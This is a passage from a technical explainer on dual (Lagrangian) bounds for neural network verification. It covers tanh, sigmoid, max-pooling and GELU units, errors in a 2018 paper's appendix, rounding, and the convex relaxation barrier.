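The derivative of tanh z is 1 − tanh² z, so the slope of μz − λ tanh z is 0 when

tanh² z = 1 − μ/λ.

This has finite solutions only if μ/λ is greater than 0 and at most 1. They are

z = ± artanh √(1 − μ/λ),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh, artanh t = ½ log((1 + t)/(1 − t)).

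Like the sigmoid, tanh is convex up to 0 and concave from 0 onwards. *Global Deterministic Optimization with Artificial Neural Networks Embedded* (2018) uses this property to construct convex and concave envelopes for tanh. As with the sigmoid, the local maximum is therefore the negative root if λ is positive and the positive root if λ is negative, and the endpoint to compare it with is u in the first case and l in the second.

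The sigmoid and tanh results agree because tanh z = 2σ(2z) − 1. Substituting y = 2z turns μz − λ tanh z into (μ/2)y − 2λσ(y) + λ, which is a sigmoid problem with multipliers μ/2 and 2λ, plus a constant. The ratio of these multipliers is μ/(4λ), so the sigmoid's limit of ¼ becomes a limit of 1 on μ/λ for tanh. A programmer can use the substitution to test one formula against the other.

With μ = 0.36 and λ = 1 on [−2, 2], the square root is exactly 0.8, and artanh 0.8 is log 3, about 1.0986. Since λ is positive, the maximum is at −1.0986, where q is −0.3955 + 0.8 = 0.4045. At the upper endpoint, 2, q is 0.72 − 0.964 = −0.244.

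### Cost per neuron

Each of these problems takes a fixed number of operations to solve. A ReLU takes two multiplications and a few comparisons. A sigmoid or tanh unit takes a division, a square root and a logarithm. It needs no new exponentials, because h(l) and h(u) stay the same when the multipliers change, and solving the quadratic already gives the value of h at the stationary point.

The per-neuron problems are therefore a small part of the computation. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, multiplying the weight matrix by the multipliers takes a million multiplications, while there are only 1,000 neuron problems. In their later paper on training, Dvijotham and colleagues write that the computation needed to get a bound from predicted multipliers grows linearly with the size of the network. The search for good multipliers repeats the calculation many times, so the total computation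 for a verification depends on how many steps the search takes.

### Two errors in the 2018 appendix

For the sigmoid, Dvijotham and colleagues derive the stationary points correctly, including the logit, but omit the logit when they define y₁ and y₂, the two candidates used in the final formula. The formula therefore treats sigmoid values as pre-activations, evaluating q at z = (1 ± √(1 − 4μ/λ))/2. Both values lie between 0 and 1, regardless of where the actual stationary points are.

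In the sigmoid example, with μ = 0.1 and λ = 1 on [−4, 4], the formulas use these points:

| z | q(z) | Role |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.418 | lower end |
| −2.063 | −0.319 | stationary point, the true maximum |
| 0.113 | −0.517 | candidate in the printed formula |
| 0.887 | −0.620 | candidate in the printed formula |
| 2.063 | −0.681 | stationary point, a local minimum |
| 4 | −0.582 | upper end |

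The printed formula compares the values at the endpoints and the two wrong candidates and returns −0.418, about 0.1 below the true maximum of −0.319. If both multipliers change sign, the formula's result is still too low. It gives 0.620, while the true maximum is 0.681, at z = 2.063.

For tanh, the appendix defines y₁ and y₂ by the same expression, with artanh √(1 − μ/λ) in both, but one of them should have a minus sign. When λ is negative, the maximum is at the positive root, so the printed formula gives the right answer. When λ is positive, the maximum is at the negative root, which the formula omits. In the tanh example, the formula compares q(−2) = 0.244, q(2) = −0.244 and q(1.0986) = −0.4045, and returns 0.244 instead of 0.4045.

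An error in one neuron's value can make the final bound false if the bound has too little slack, as in the small network. With sigmoid units and the multipliers used above, the printed formula gives each neuron a value of 0.5313 instead of 0.5344. The total falls to 1.4558, below the true maximum of 1.4621. A verifier using this formula would certify that the output never exceeds 1.46, but it does at a = 1, b = 0.

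With tanh units, the printed formula gives a correct upper limit on the output of the same network, since λ is −1. To prove a lower limit, a verifier maximises the negated output, and λ becomes +1. At a = −1 and b = 0, the output is −2 tanh(1), about −1.523. With μ = 0.42 for both neurons, the correct formula gives this value as the lower limit, up to rounding. The printed formula gives −1.088, so the verifier would wrongly certify that the output never falls below −1.1.

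Both mistakes lower the result because the method only evaluates q at points of the interval, and no such value can exceed the maximum. An unnecessary candidate therefore does no harm, but a missing one can make the result too small. A simple test is to evaluate q on a fine grid of points in the interval. If any of these values is clearly higher than the formula's result, the formula is wrong.

The printed error may not have been in the authors' code, so it isn't evidence against their experiments. But it matters to anyone who implements the method from the paper. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018), for instance, refers readers to this appendix for the tanh and sigmoid formulas.

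### The maximum as a convex conjugate

Convex analysis has a name for the quantity that each neuron contributes. The convex conjugate of a function f, also called the Fenchel conjugate, is the function

f*(y) = maximum over x of xy − f(x).

Let f equal λh inside the neuron's interval and infinity outside it, so that the maximum is never outside the interval. The neuron's value is then f*(μ). The interval's limits are essential, as they were for the ReLUs of the small network, because without them the conjugate of the sigmoid would be infinite for every μ except 0.

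The conjugate has a simple geometric meaning. A number v is at least as large as the maximum of μz − λh(z) exactly when

μz − v ≤ λh(z) for every z in the interval.

The neuron's value is the smallest v for which the line μz − v stays on or below the curve λh(z). In the sigmoid example, v = −0.319 gives the line 0.1z + 0.319, which touches the sigmoid at z = −2.063 and lies below it elsewhere on [−4, 4]. The printed formula gives v = −0.418. The resulting line, 0.1z + 0.418, is not a valid lower limit on the neuron's output, because at z = −2.063 its height is 0.212 and the sigmoid's is 0.113. Lines that stay on or below the curve also connect the multipliers to the curve's convex hull, which determines how tight the best bound can be.

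Wong and colleagues build their method from a conjugate for each operation in the network. They prove that the final bound stays valid if any upper bound replaces a conjugate, and note that a tighter replacement gives a tighter final bound. For an ambiguous ReLU, they fix μ at u/(u − l) times λ, the ratio that makes the values at the two ends equal when λ is negative. This restricts the choice of multipliers but lets a single backward pass set them all. Their proof also means that, for other functions, a verifier can safely overestimate a neuron's maximum, which is useful when rounding makes the exact maximum unavailable.

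### Rounding

The formulas give the exact maximum in exact arithmetic, but computers round. Rounding has a limited effect for a ReLU because the computer already stores the candidates l, 0 and u, so only the products and sums can be slightly off. For the sigmoid and tanh, the program computes the stationary point with a square root and a logarithm, so rounding shifts the point and the program evaluates q only near the maximum. The value there is usually slightly below the maximum and never above it, so it is unsafe to use as an upper bound.

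The loss is tiny because the curve is nearly flat at its top. If the computed point is off by δ, q falls short by about half of δ² times the size of its second derivative. In the sigmoid example, the second derivative at the maximum is about −0.077, so using z = −2.06 instead of −2.0634 lowers the result by less than 0.0000005. Even z = −2 lowers it by only 0.00016. But a proof needs a number that is certainly not too low, and a bound may have almost no margin. In the small network with ReLUs, the multipliers (−¼, −¼) bounded the violation of the 3.5 rule by exactly 0, so any shortfall there would have mattered.

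A tangent line removes this error. Suppose λ is positive, so that q is concave for z ≤ 0, and let t be any point of the interval in that region, such as the computed stationary point. A concave curve lies on or below each of its tangents, so for every allowed z ≤ 0,

q(z) ≤ q(t) + q′(t)(z − t).

The right-hand side is a straight line, so its maximum over the concave part is at l or min(u, 0). If the interval extends beyond 0, q is convex there and its maximum on that part is at 0 or u. At 0, the tangent is already at least q(0), so only q(u) remains to be compared. When λ is negative, the concave part is on the right and the same argument applies in mirror image. For both functions, the largest of these values is a safe upper bound even if t is a poor estimate of the maximiser.

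In the example, the tangent at t = −2 has slope −0.005, and its highest value on the concave part is −0.3092, at z = −4. This is 0.0098 above the true maximum. With t = −2.06, the excess is 0.0005. The excess shrinks in proportion to the error in t, whereas the shortfall of q(t) shrinks with the square of that error, so the tangent adds more error than it removes. When t is accurate to seven digits, though, the excess is below one ten-millionth.

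Rounding can cause a large error in the stationary point when μ/λ is very small, because the smaller solution of the quadratic is then half the difference between 1 and a number very close to 1. For example, with μ/λ = 5 × 10⁻⁹, single-precision arithmetic rounds 1 − 4μ/λ to 1, so the computed solution is 0 and its logit is minus infinity. The correct stationary point is about −19. A program can avoid this error by computing the larger solution first and dividing μ/λ by it, since the two solutions multiply to μ/λ.

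The tangent bound does not account for rounding errors in computing q and its slope. In single precision, for example, σ(20) rounds to 1, about 2 × 10⁻⁹ above its true value, and for positive λ this makes −λσ(z) too small. One remedy is to carry an interval through every operation, rounding its lower end down and its upper end up. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) applies this form of interval arithmetic to robustness certificates. For each neuron, the program would use the upper end of the interval for the tangent bound. Rounding errors from all the neurons and matrix products add up, so the whole calculation needs interval arithmetic.

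These errors can change a verifier's answer. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs to a trained network that contradict a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed a network for which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* points out that the inputs they found lie outside the certified radius of the original test images. This makes the attack less direct, but the verifier's claims about the inputs it covered were still false.

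Even a perfectly rounded bound applies to a network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network does its own rounding. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the precision and order of the floating-point operations in the system that runs them, and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier tested. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, so the result matters most when the network comes from an untrusted source. Guarding against such networks requires bounds on every output that the deployed arithmetic could produce, and Szász and colleagues argue that these bounds are much harder to compute.

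## How are max-pooling and units without a closed formula handled?

The formulas for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh apply to neurons that turn one number into one number. A max-pooling unit takes k numbers, y₁ to yₖ, and passes on the largest. Its linking constraint x = max(y₁, …, yₖ) has a single multiplier λ, while each input has its own multiplier μⱼ from the equation that produces it. The unit's problem is therefore to

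maximise μᵀy − λ max(y₁, …, yₖ), with each yⱼ between lⱼ and uⱼ.

A program can't choose the inputs to max-pooling one at a time. Raising y₁ changes the maximum only if y₁ is or becomes the largest input, which depends on the others.

When pooling windows overlap, one number feeds several units. Repeating the row of the weight matrix that produces this number gives each unit its own copy with its own multiplier, so each unit can again be handled separately. The copies may then take different values, which can loosen the bound.

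### Trying each input as the largest

Dvijotham and colleagues solve the problem by cases. Suppose yᵢ is the largest input and has the value t. The term −λ max(y) is then −λt, and every other input must stay at or below t. An input with a non-negative μⱼ should be as large as possible, so it goes to min(uⱼ, t). An input with a negative μⱼ goes to its lower limit. This leaves a function of t alone,

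φᵢ(t) = (μᵢ − λ)t + Σ μⱼ min(uⱼ, t) + Σ μⱼlⱼ,

where the first sum runs over the other inputs with μⱼ ≥ 0 and the second over those with μⱼ < 0. Since t is the maximum, it cannot lie below any input's lower limit, so it ranges from the largest of the lower limits up to uᵢ. If this range is empty, yᵢ is never the largest and the program skips it.

Each term min(uⱼ, t) rises with slope 1 until t reaches uⱼ and is flat after that. The slope of φᵢ is therefore μᵢ − λ plus the sum of the non-negative μⱼ with uⱼ above t. This slope can only fall as t grows, so φᵢ is concave and piecewise linear. Its maximum is at an end of the range or at the uⱼ where the slope stops being positive. A binary search on the slope finds this point exactly, as does evaluating φᵢ at both ends and at every uⱼ between them. The program repeats this for each i and keeps the largest value.

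A two-by-two window has four inputs, each with at most five candidate values of t, so 20 evaluations are enough. For larger windows, a program can sort the upper limits once and store running sums of the multipliers. Each search then takes about log k steps, and the total grows like k log k.

Checking the sign of λ reduces the computation further. If λ is negative, −λ max(y) is the largest of the numbers −λyᵢ, so the program can maximise the linear function μᵀy − λyᵢ over the whole box for each i. Each of these functions reaches its maximum at a corner of the box. If λ is positive, choosing t above every input only lowers the objective, so the program doesn't have to specify which input equals t and needs one search instead of k.

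With positive λ, however, the corners of the box are not enough. Let y₁ lie in [0, 2] and y₂ in [−1, 1], with μ = (1, 1) and λ = 1.5. The objective is y₁ + y₂ − 1.5 max(y₁, y₂), and its values at the corners are:

| y₁ | y₂ | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

If y₁ is the largest, φ₁(t) = −0.5t + min(1, t) on [0, 2], which rises to 0.5 at t = 1 and then falls. If y₂ is the largest, φ₂(t) = 0.5t on [0, 1], which also reaches 0.5 at t = 1. The true maximum is 0.5, at the point (1, 1) in the middle of an edge. A verifier that checked only corners would take 0 as the maximum and could certify a false rule.

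A ReLU is a max-pool over two inputs, one of them fixed at 0, and in this case the method gives the ReLU formula. In image networks, a pool often follows a layer of ReLUs. Together they compute max(0, y₁, …, yₖ), so a program can treat them as one pool with an extra input fixed at 0. Merging them removes a set of linking constraints from the relaxation, and the best bound can only improve or stay the same.

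### Two errors in the printed solution

The 2018 appendix prints the last term of φᵢ as −(μᵢ − λ)yᵢ, but the sign should be positive. In the example, the printed version gives 2 instead of 0.5, which is a valid but loose upper bound. With λ = 0.5 and everything else unchanged, the true maximum is 2, at (2, 1), but the printed version gives 0.5, so a verifier that used it could certify a false rule.

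The appendix also lets yᵢ range over its whole interval, including values below another input's lower limit. This adds impossible cases, which can raise but never lower the true maximum of φᵢ. With λ = 2 in the example, the correct answer is 0, but even with the sign corrected the formula gives 1, because it treats y₂ = −1 as the largest input even though y₁ is at least 0. The wider range also breaks concavity. In the original example, the function for y₂ falls as y₂ goes from −1 to 0 and rises as it goes from 0 to 1, so a binary search on the slope may finish at the wrong end of the interval.

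### Rewriting the maximum with ReLUs

A program that already handles ReLUs can avoid the pooling problem altogether. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) and its successor, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), split a pool into pairwise maxima and write each of these as

max(v, w) = ReLU(v − w) + ReLU(w − l) + l,

where l is a lower limit on w. Because the second ReLU is always on, one is enough to carry w through the layer, instead of the two in Bollig's formula.

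A pool of four inputs becomes three pairwise maxima in two layers, with six ReLUs. The direct solution has five multipliers for this pool, and the rewritten one has twelve, two per ReLU. The verifier also needs intermediate bounds for every new neuron. A pool of k inputs takes log₂ k hidden layers, rounded up. *The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling* (2022) proves that no smaller network can compute the maximum if its weights are restricted, in essence, to forming pairwise maxima.

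Rewriting can also loosen the bound. On the same box, the largest value of max(y₁, y₂) is 2, and the direct solution gives this bound with both μ at 0. After rewriting, the output is y₂ + ReLU(s), where s = y₁ − y₂ lies in [−1, 3]. The equation for s adds a multiplier, and its best value, −¾, gives a bound of 2.5. Rewriting the maximum as y₁ + ReLU(y₂ − y₁) also gives 2.5.

Keeping the old upper limit of 2 on the pool's output would fix this example but not the general problem. For the objective max(y₁, y₂) − ½y₁, the true maximum is 1, but the rewritten version gives 4/3 even with that limit.

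The extra looseness comes from relaxing a ReLU whose input combines several variables. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) with both inputs between 0 and 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the standard relaxation allows an output of 0.25, while the tightest convex relaxation allows only 0 because the output is at most ½x₂ throughout the box. The standard relaxation uses only the sum x₁ + x₂, so it gives the same upper bound at every point with the same sum. Anderson and colleagues show that the gap can be arbitrarily large, and they derive exact convex descriptions for the maximum of several linear functions over a box.

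Even so, rewriting max-pooling with ReLUs can work well in practice. *CAPM* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) keeps a running maximum, which starts at 0 because its pools follow ReLUs, and adds ReLU(yⱼ − running maximum) to it for each input yⱼ. It bounds each difference by interval arithmetic and applies a dual method developed by Wong and Kolter. For a pool with K inputs, this takes K times as much computation as that method.

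On a small network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of colour images, Bai and colleagues' verifier, CAPM, verified 87.5% of the correctly classified images at a perturbation of 0.0024. PRIMA, a verifier that relaxes groups of neurons together, verified 26%. On their largest network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, CAPM verified only 73%, compared with 86% for both PRIMA and DeepPoly, a verifier based on linear bounds. CAPM was faster, however, taking 338 seconds per image, compared with 1,493 for DeepPoly and 5,560 for PRIMA.

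Their comparison with α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, is less informative because they counted an image as unverified whenever it triggered that verifier's branch and bound. None of these comparisons tests the rewriting against the exact pooling solution in the same dual bound. Bai and colleagues also point out that the 2018 paper analysed max-pooling but didn't test it.

Other verifiers bound the pool directly with linear functions. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the maximum had no standard relaxation and proposes one. *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2022) claims to give the provably tightest linear bounds for a single pool. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) builds its bounds from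 the two largest values among the inputs' upper and lower limits.

The exact pooling solution is also useful for these methods. With μ = −a and λ = −1, it gives the smallest v for which the linear function aᵀy + v is at least max(y) everywhere in the box.

### Cutting the interval into pieces

Some one-input units have no convenient formula for their stationary points. One example is GELU, which is common in language models and multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A program would have to search for the stationary points numerically, and, as with rounding, the result could be slightly too low.

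For such functions, Dvijotham and colleagues propose bounding the two terms of μz − λh(z) separately. Over the whole interval this is very loose, so they first cut it into pieces. On a piece [a, b], the maximum is at most

max(μa, μb) + max(−λh(a), −λh(b)),

and the largest of these values over all pieces bounds the neuron's problem.

The second term is valid only if h is monotone on the piece, which the appendix doesn't mention. For example, if h(z) = sin z on [0, π] with μ = 0 and λ = −1, the formula with a single piece gives 0, because the sine is 0 at both ends, but the maximum is 1. Three equal pieces give 0.866, which is still too low. Cutting at π/2 makes the sine monotone on each piece, and the formula then gives exactly 1. For GELU, one cut at its lowest point, near z = −0.75, is enough. If the turning points are unknown, the program can replace h(a) and h(b) with any valid lower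 and upper limits on h over the piece.

On a monotone piece, the bound is exact if both terms are largest at the same end. Otherwise, comparing it with the true value at each end shows that the excess is at most |μ|(b − a) and also at most |λ| |h(b) − h(a)|. The error therefore shrinks at least in proportion to the width of the pieces. The sigmoid example with μ = 0.1 and λ = 1 on [−4, 4], where the true maximum is −0.319, follows this closely:

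| Equal pieces | Bound | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.382 | 0.701 |
| 8 | −0.219 | 0.100 |
| 80 | −0.309 | 0.010 |
| 800 | −0.318 | 0.001 |

A bound M on the absolute value of the second derivative of h gives faster convergence. On a piece of width w, the curve μz − λh(z) rises above the straight line between its ends by at most |λ|Mw²/8. Its maximum is therefore at most the larger end value plus this amount, whether or not h is monotone. For the sigmoid, M is about 0.0962. Eight pieces then give −0.307, which is almost as good as the first method with 80 pieces.

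The program can store the values of h at the cuts, so handling new multipliers requires only multiplications, additions and comparisons. With 80 pieces per neuron, a layer of 1,000 neurons has 80,000 pieces to check, which still takes much less computation than multiplying by the layer's weight matrix.

Cutting the interval within a single neuron's problem can at best recover the exact dual bound for the given multipliers. Branch and bound also cuts intervals, but it bounds the whole network again for each part, so its result can fall below the best dual bound. However, its number of cases multiplies with each neuron it cuts, while the pieces in separate neuron problems only add up.

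*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends branch and bound to units such as GELU and sine. The method computes good points for splitting a unit's input range in advance, by minimising the area between the linear bounds on the two parts, and stores them in a table. On one network with sine units, this raised the share of verified cases from 4% to 60%.

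### Envelopes that a verifier builds once

Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, solve the same one-neuron problem for a different kind of verifier. Their method, SLiR, uses bound propagation, which replaces each unit with one line above its curve and one below, and passes these lines backwards through the network. The smallest valid offset for an upper line with slope m is the solution of the per-neuron problem with μ = −m and λ = −1. The search for good slopes changes m many times, and the program has to solve the problem again each time.

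SLiR uses exact stationary points for the sigmoid, tanh and ELU (z for positive z and eᶻ − 1 otherwise). For other functions h, it needs only a Lipschitz constant, which limits how steeply h can rise or fall. The program first approximates h by straight pieces and then shifts each piece up or down until it lies above or below the curve.

SLiR uses the Piyavskii method to find a safe shift. Between two sampled points, the limit on the function's steepness confines it to the region between lines drawn from those points. SLiR takes its next sample where this region extends furthest. It repeats this until the remaining uncertainty is small or it reaches a set number of steps, and the bound is valid whenever the search stops.

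The envelopes are valid for every slope, so the program builds them once, before the search. Each one-neuron problem has only straight pieces, and the program checks their ends, including both sides of any jump. The same envelopes would work in the Lagrangian method. The lower envelope would replace h when λ is positive, and the upper one when λ is negative.

Kern and colleagues' results suggest that the approximation only slightly reduces the number of images verified. On a sigmoid network with six layers of 500 neurons, SLiR verified 33 of 100 images with exact stationary points and 31 with envelopes. On each of the corresponding tanh and ELU networks, the two versions verified the same number of images. α-CROWN, the bound-propagation part of α,β-CROWN, also verified 33 images on the sigmoid network, in less time.

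The gains are larger for units that α-CROWN has to break into simpler operations. On MNIST networks with Mish units, z tanh(log(1 + eᶻ)), SLiR verified 66 images and α-CROWN verified 6. For GELU, which α-CROWN handles with a relaxation designed for it, SLiR verified 75 and α-CROWN 70. LinSyn, an older tool that computes one fixed pair of lines for each neuron, verified 72. Much of the advantage over α-CROWN on other units therefore probably comes from not breaking the function into simpler operations.

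### Products and quotients

Some networks multiply two computed numbers, as in the attention layers of transformers. For a product unit, the problem is to maximise μ₁y₁ + μ₂y₂ − λy₁y₂ over a box. This expression is linear in each variable when the other is fixed, so checking the box's four corners always finds the maximum, unlike with max-pooling. A quotient y₁/y₂ with positive y₂ is linear only in y₁, which leaves two one-variable problems in y₂, one for each limit of y₁.

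Bound propagation needs a linear function above or below a product of two variables. *GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) chooses among the standard McCormick planes, which touch the product's graph along edges of the box, according to their values on the current box. It derives similar bounds for quotients, powers and trigonometric functions, and combines them with multipliers and branch and bound. The solver handled 421 of 505 general optimisation problems within three minutes each, compared with 401 for the commercial solver Gurobi. These were not neural network problems, so the result is better evidence for the bounds on individual operations than for performance in verification.

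## How close does the bound come to the true worst case?

When a program solves the small problems exactly, the dual bound depends only on the multipliers and the intermediate bounds. For the small network, the best multipliers gave a bound of 3, although the true maximum is 2. A general theorem about Lagrangian relaxation explains this gap and gives the best bound that multipliers can reach on any network.

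### The convex-hull principle

A Lagrangian relaxation moves some constraints of a problem into the objective, weighted by multipliers, and keeps the others. Let X be the set of points that satisfy the kept constraints. In 1974 Geoffrion proved that, if the objective and the moved constraints are linear, the best bound over all multipliers equals the optimum of the original problem with X replaced by its convex hull. The original theorem also requires that the problem has a solution and that X is either finite or the set of all integer points in a polyhedron with rational coefficients (Dey, Meunier and Morán, 2025, *Geoffrion’s Theorem Beyond Finiteness and Rationality*).

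For fixed multipliers the Lagrangian is linear, so its maximum over X equals its maximum over the hull of X, as with the cross-shaped input set. Replacing X with its hull therefore leaves the dual bound unchanged for every choice of multipliers. The enlarged problem is convex, so its lowest dual bound normally equals its optimum.

Dey and colleagues construct integer programs with irrational coefficients for which the equality fails, though X is unbounded in all of them. They also prove that the equality holds for any kind of set, as long as the closed hull's intersection with every box is a polytope and the enlarged problem has an optimal solution. This covers ReLU networks whose inputs range over a box. For a sigmoid, the hull has curved sides, but it is closed and bounded, so a standard minimax theorem gives the same equality.

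To apply the principle to a network, we need a linear Lagrangian, and the term −λh(z) is not linear in z. Giving the neuron's output its own name, y, solves this. The term becomes −λy, and the kept constraint is that the point (z, y) lies on the graph of h between the neuron's limits l and u. No kept constraint involves two neurons, so each graph grows to its own hull independently of the others. The best dual bound is therefore the maximum of cᵀxᴸ + d when

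- every equation z = Wx + b holds exactly,
- x⁰ lies in the convex hull of S, and
- each neuron's pre-activation and activation form a point in the convex hull of its graph.

This relaxation gives the tightest bound of any method that relaxes neurons one at a time over the same intervals, because any convex set that contains a neuron's graph also contains the graph's convex hull. The best multipliers give exactly this bound.

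Frangioni (2004) points out in *About Lagrangian Methods in Integer Optimization* that nearly all algorithms for finding good multipliers also produce an approximate solution of the enlarged problem, or can be modified to do so. When S is convex, that solution includes an allowed input, which a verifier can run through the network to check whether it is a counterexample.

### The triangle

For an ambiguous ReLU, the hull of the graph is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, describes it with three inequalities:

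x ≥ 0, x ≥ z, and x ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

A unit that is always on has x = z, and one that is always off has x = 0. If the inputs form a box, the relaxed problem is a linear program. Ehlers used this program inside a complete verifier, in which a logic solver chooses which units are on and the linear program rules out choices that cannot work.

Dvijotham and colleagues prove directly that their best dual bound equals the optimum of this linear program. At first sight this is surprising, because their formula for one neuron, max(μl, 0, (μ − λ)u), makes no use of the triangle's upper side. To see where the upper side went, take the dual of the linear program. Give the constraint x ≥ ReLU(z) a multiplier α ≥ 0 and the upper side a multiplier β ≥ 0, and write s for the slope u/(u − l). The Lagrangian then contains

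α(x − ReLU(z)) + β(s(z − l) − x).

The coefficient of x is α − β, which takes the place of λ. The terms in z are μz + βs(z − l) − αReLU(z), and they are straight on each side of 0, so only three points matter:

| z | Value |
|---|---|
| l | μl |
| 0 | −βsl |
| u | (μ − λ)u |

Only the middle value contains β, and it rises with β because l is negative. The best β is therefore the smallest one allowed. Since α = λ + β must not be negative, that β is 0 if λ ≥ 0 and −λ if λ < 0.

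In the first case the middle value is 0, and the result is the formula above. In the second case the middle value is λul/(u − l), which is positive. It never exceeds the larger of the other two values, because it is their weighted average, with weights u/(u − l) and −l/(u − l). Therefore neither the middle value nor 0 can be the only maximum, and the formula is again correct. The two duals are equal for every μ and λ, and a linear program's optimum equals its best dual bound.

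The triangle already keeps x between 0 and u, so also limiting the hidden activations to between h(l) and h(u) excludes no further points and cannot improve the best bound. Salman and colleagues therefore get the same best bound without these limits.

According to the 2018 paper, the method reduces to Ehlers's linear program for all piecewise linear networks, but the paper's proof covers only ReLUs. With max-pooling, the dual bound can be lower than the linear program's. For example, a pool might have inputs y₁ in [0, 2] and y₂ in [−1, 1]. Ehlers's constraints require the output x to be at least as large as each input and at most y₁ + y₂ + 1. For the objective x − ½y₁, they allow x = 2 at y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 1, so the bound is 2. Adding an upper limit of 2 on x doesn't change this. Solving the pooling step exactly gives 1, which is the true maximum. Ehlers describes the pooling constraints as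 the tightest linear ones, but that is right only if the inputs have no upper limits.

### Sigmoid, tanh and other functions

Salman and colleagues prove the equivalence for a much larger class of functions. Over an interval, the convex hull of the graph of a function h lies between the greatest convex function below h and the smallest concave function above it. For a sigmoid on a wide interval around 0, the upper boundary is a straight line from the left end of the curve until it meets the curve at a tangent, and then it follows the curve. The lower boundary follows the curve from the left end, then leaves it along a tangent line to the right end.

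The proof first shows that replacing h by these two envelopes does not change the dual bound. A neuron's contribution is a convex conjugate, and by the Fenchel–Moreau theorem a function has the same conjugate as its convex envelope. This step requires that each pre-activation in the layer feed at most one unit. Functions that act on each neuron separately and max-pooling with non-overlapping windows meet this condition. Max-pooling with overlapping windows meets it only after each unit has received its own copies of its inputs.

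We still have to show that the relaxed problem's optimum equals its best dual bound. The usual test, Slater's condition, requires a point strictly inside all the inequality constraints, and some networks have no such point. For example, a ReLU with weights of 0 and a bias of −1 always has input z = −1. If the limits on its input are −1 and 1, the triangle has no height at z = −1, so there is no strictly interior point.

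Salman and colleagues instead assume that both envelopes have bounded slopes and that S is convex. They then show that small errors in the constraints change the relaxed optimum at most in proportion to their size. This closes the gap and guarantees that finite multipliers attain the best bound, which the minimax theorem does not guarantee. The result covers ReLU, ELU, sigmoid and tanh units, step functions, polynomials and non-overlapping pools.

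Verification methods that relax each neuron separately share a limit on how tight their bounds can be, called the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to many methods that look quite different, such as DeepPoly, CROWN (the predecessor of α,β-CROWN) and the dual method of Wong and Kolter, because they all compute quick approximate solutions of a single-neuron relaxation. It does not apply to semidefinite relaxations, which can represent interactions between the neurons of a layer.

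### Why the small network stops at 3

Both neurons of the small network have the limits −2 and 2, so the upper side of each triangle is x ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two inequalities gives

x₁ + x₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = a + 2 ≤ 3.

The relaxation attains 3 at a = 1, b = 0. Both pre-activations are then 1, and each triangle allows an activation of 1.5, although the ReLU outputs 1. Therefore, no multipliers can give a bound below 3, and (−½, −½) are optimal.

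The extra height of each triangle at z is 1 − |z|/2, which is largest at z = 0 and zero at −2 and 2. The relaxation would be exact if both neurons were at an end of their interval, but no input puts them there, because |z₁| + |z₂| equals twice the larger of |a| and |b| and so is at most 2. When one neuron is at an end, the other must be at 0, where its extra height is largest. The total slack, 2 − (|z₁| + |z₂|)/2, is therefore at least 1 for every input.

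Each triangle is as small as it can be for its own interval. The bound is still loose because the two intervals together allow a square of pre-activations, while the network reaches only the diamond inside it. To exclude the rest of the square, a verifier needs constraints that couple the neurons, or a description of each neuron that includes more than its pre-activation.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) takes the second route. It still treats each neuron alone, but relaxes the ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. In the small network, such a relaxation includes x₁ ≤ 1 + b and x₂ ≤ 1 − b, and these upper bounds sum to exactly 2. The "best single-neuron relaxation" is therefore the best only among relaxations in terms of z.

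When sigmoids replaced the ReLUs, the dual bound equaled the true maximum, 2σ(1). The two intervals still describe a square, but this doesn't loosen the bound here. On [−2, 2], the upper side of the hull coincides with the sigmoid from about z = 0.92 upward, and the relaxed optimum puts both neurons at z = 1. The bound is exact whenever the relaxation has an optimum at which every neuron lies on the curve of its activation function.

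### The gap on trained networks

The small network shows that a gap is possible. Salman and colleagues measured how large it is in practice on ReLU networks by solving the linear program exactly instead of searching for multipliers. They also used linear programs to compute the limits on every hidden pre-activation. In total, they solved around 100 million problems on a cluster of 1,000 machines, which took more than 22 years of processor time.

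They compared the result with the method of Wong and Kolter, which sets all multipliers in a single backward pass. For a reference value they used a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, with a time limit of an hour. The first experiment measured the robust error on MNIST, the share of test images for which some allowed change leads to a wrong label. These are their results for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons:

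| Training | ε | True robust error | Exact linear program | Wong and Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On attacked images | 0.03 | 4.2–5.8% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| To lower the Wong–Kolter bound | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |
| To lower the Wong–Kolter bound | 0.3 | 59.9% | 60.2% | 66.9% |

(The true error is a range where the complete verifier ran out of time.)

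In the third row, solving the relaxation exactly lowers the bound by about 10 percentage points, but at least 27 points of looseness remain. A better search for multipliers cannot reduce this remaining looseness unless it also finds better intermediate bounds.

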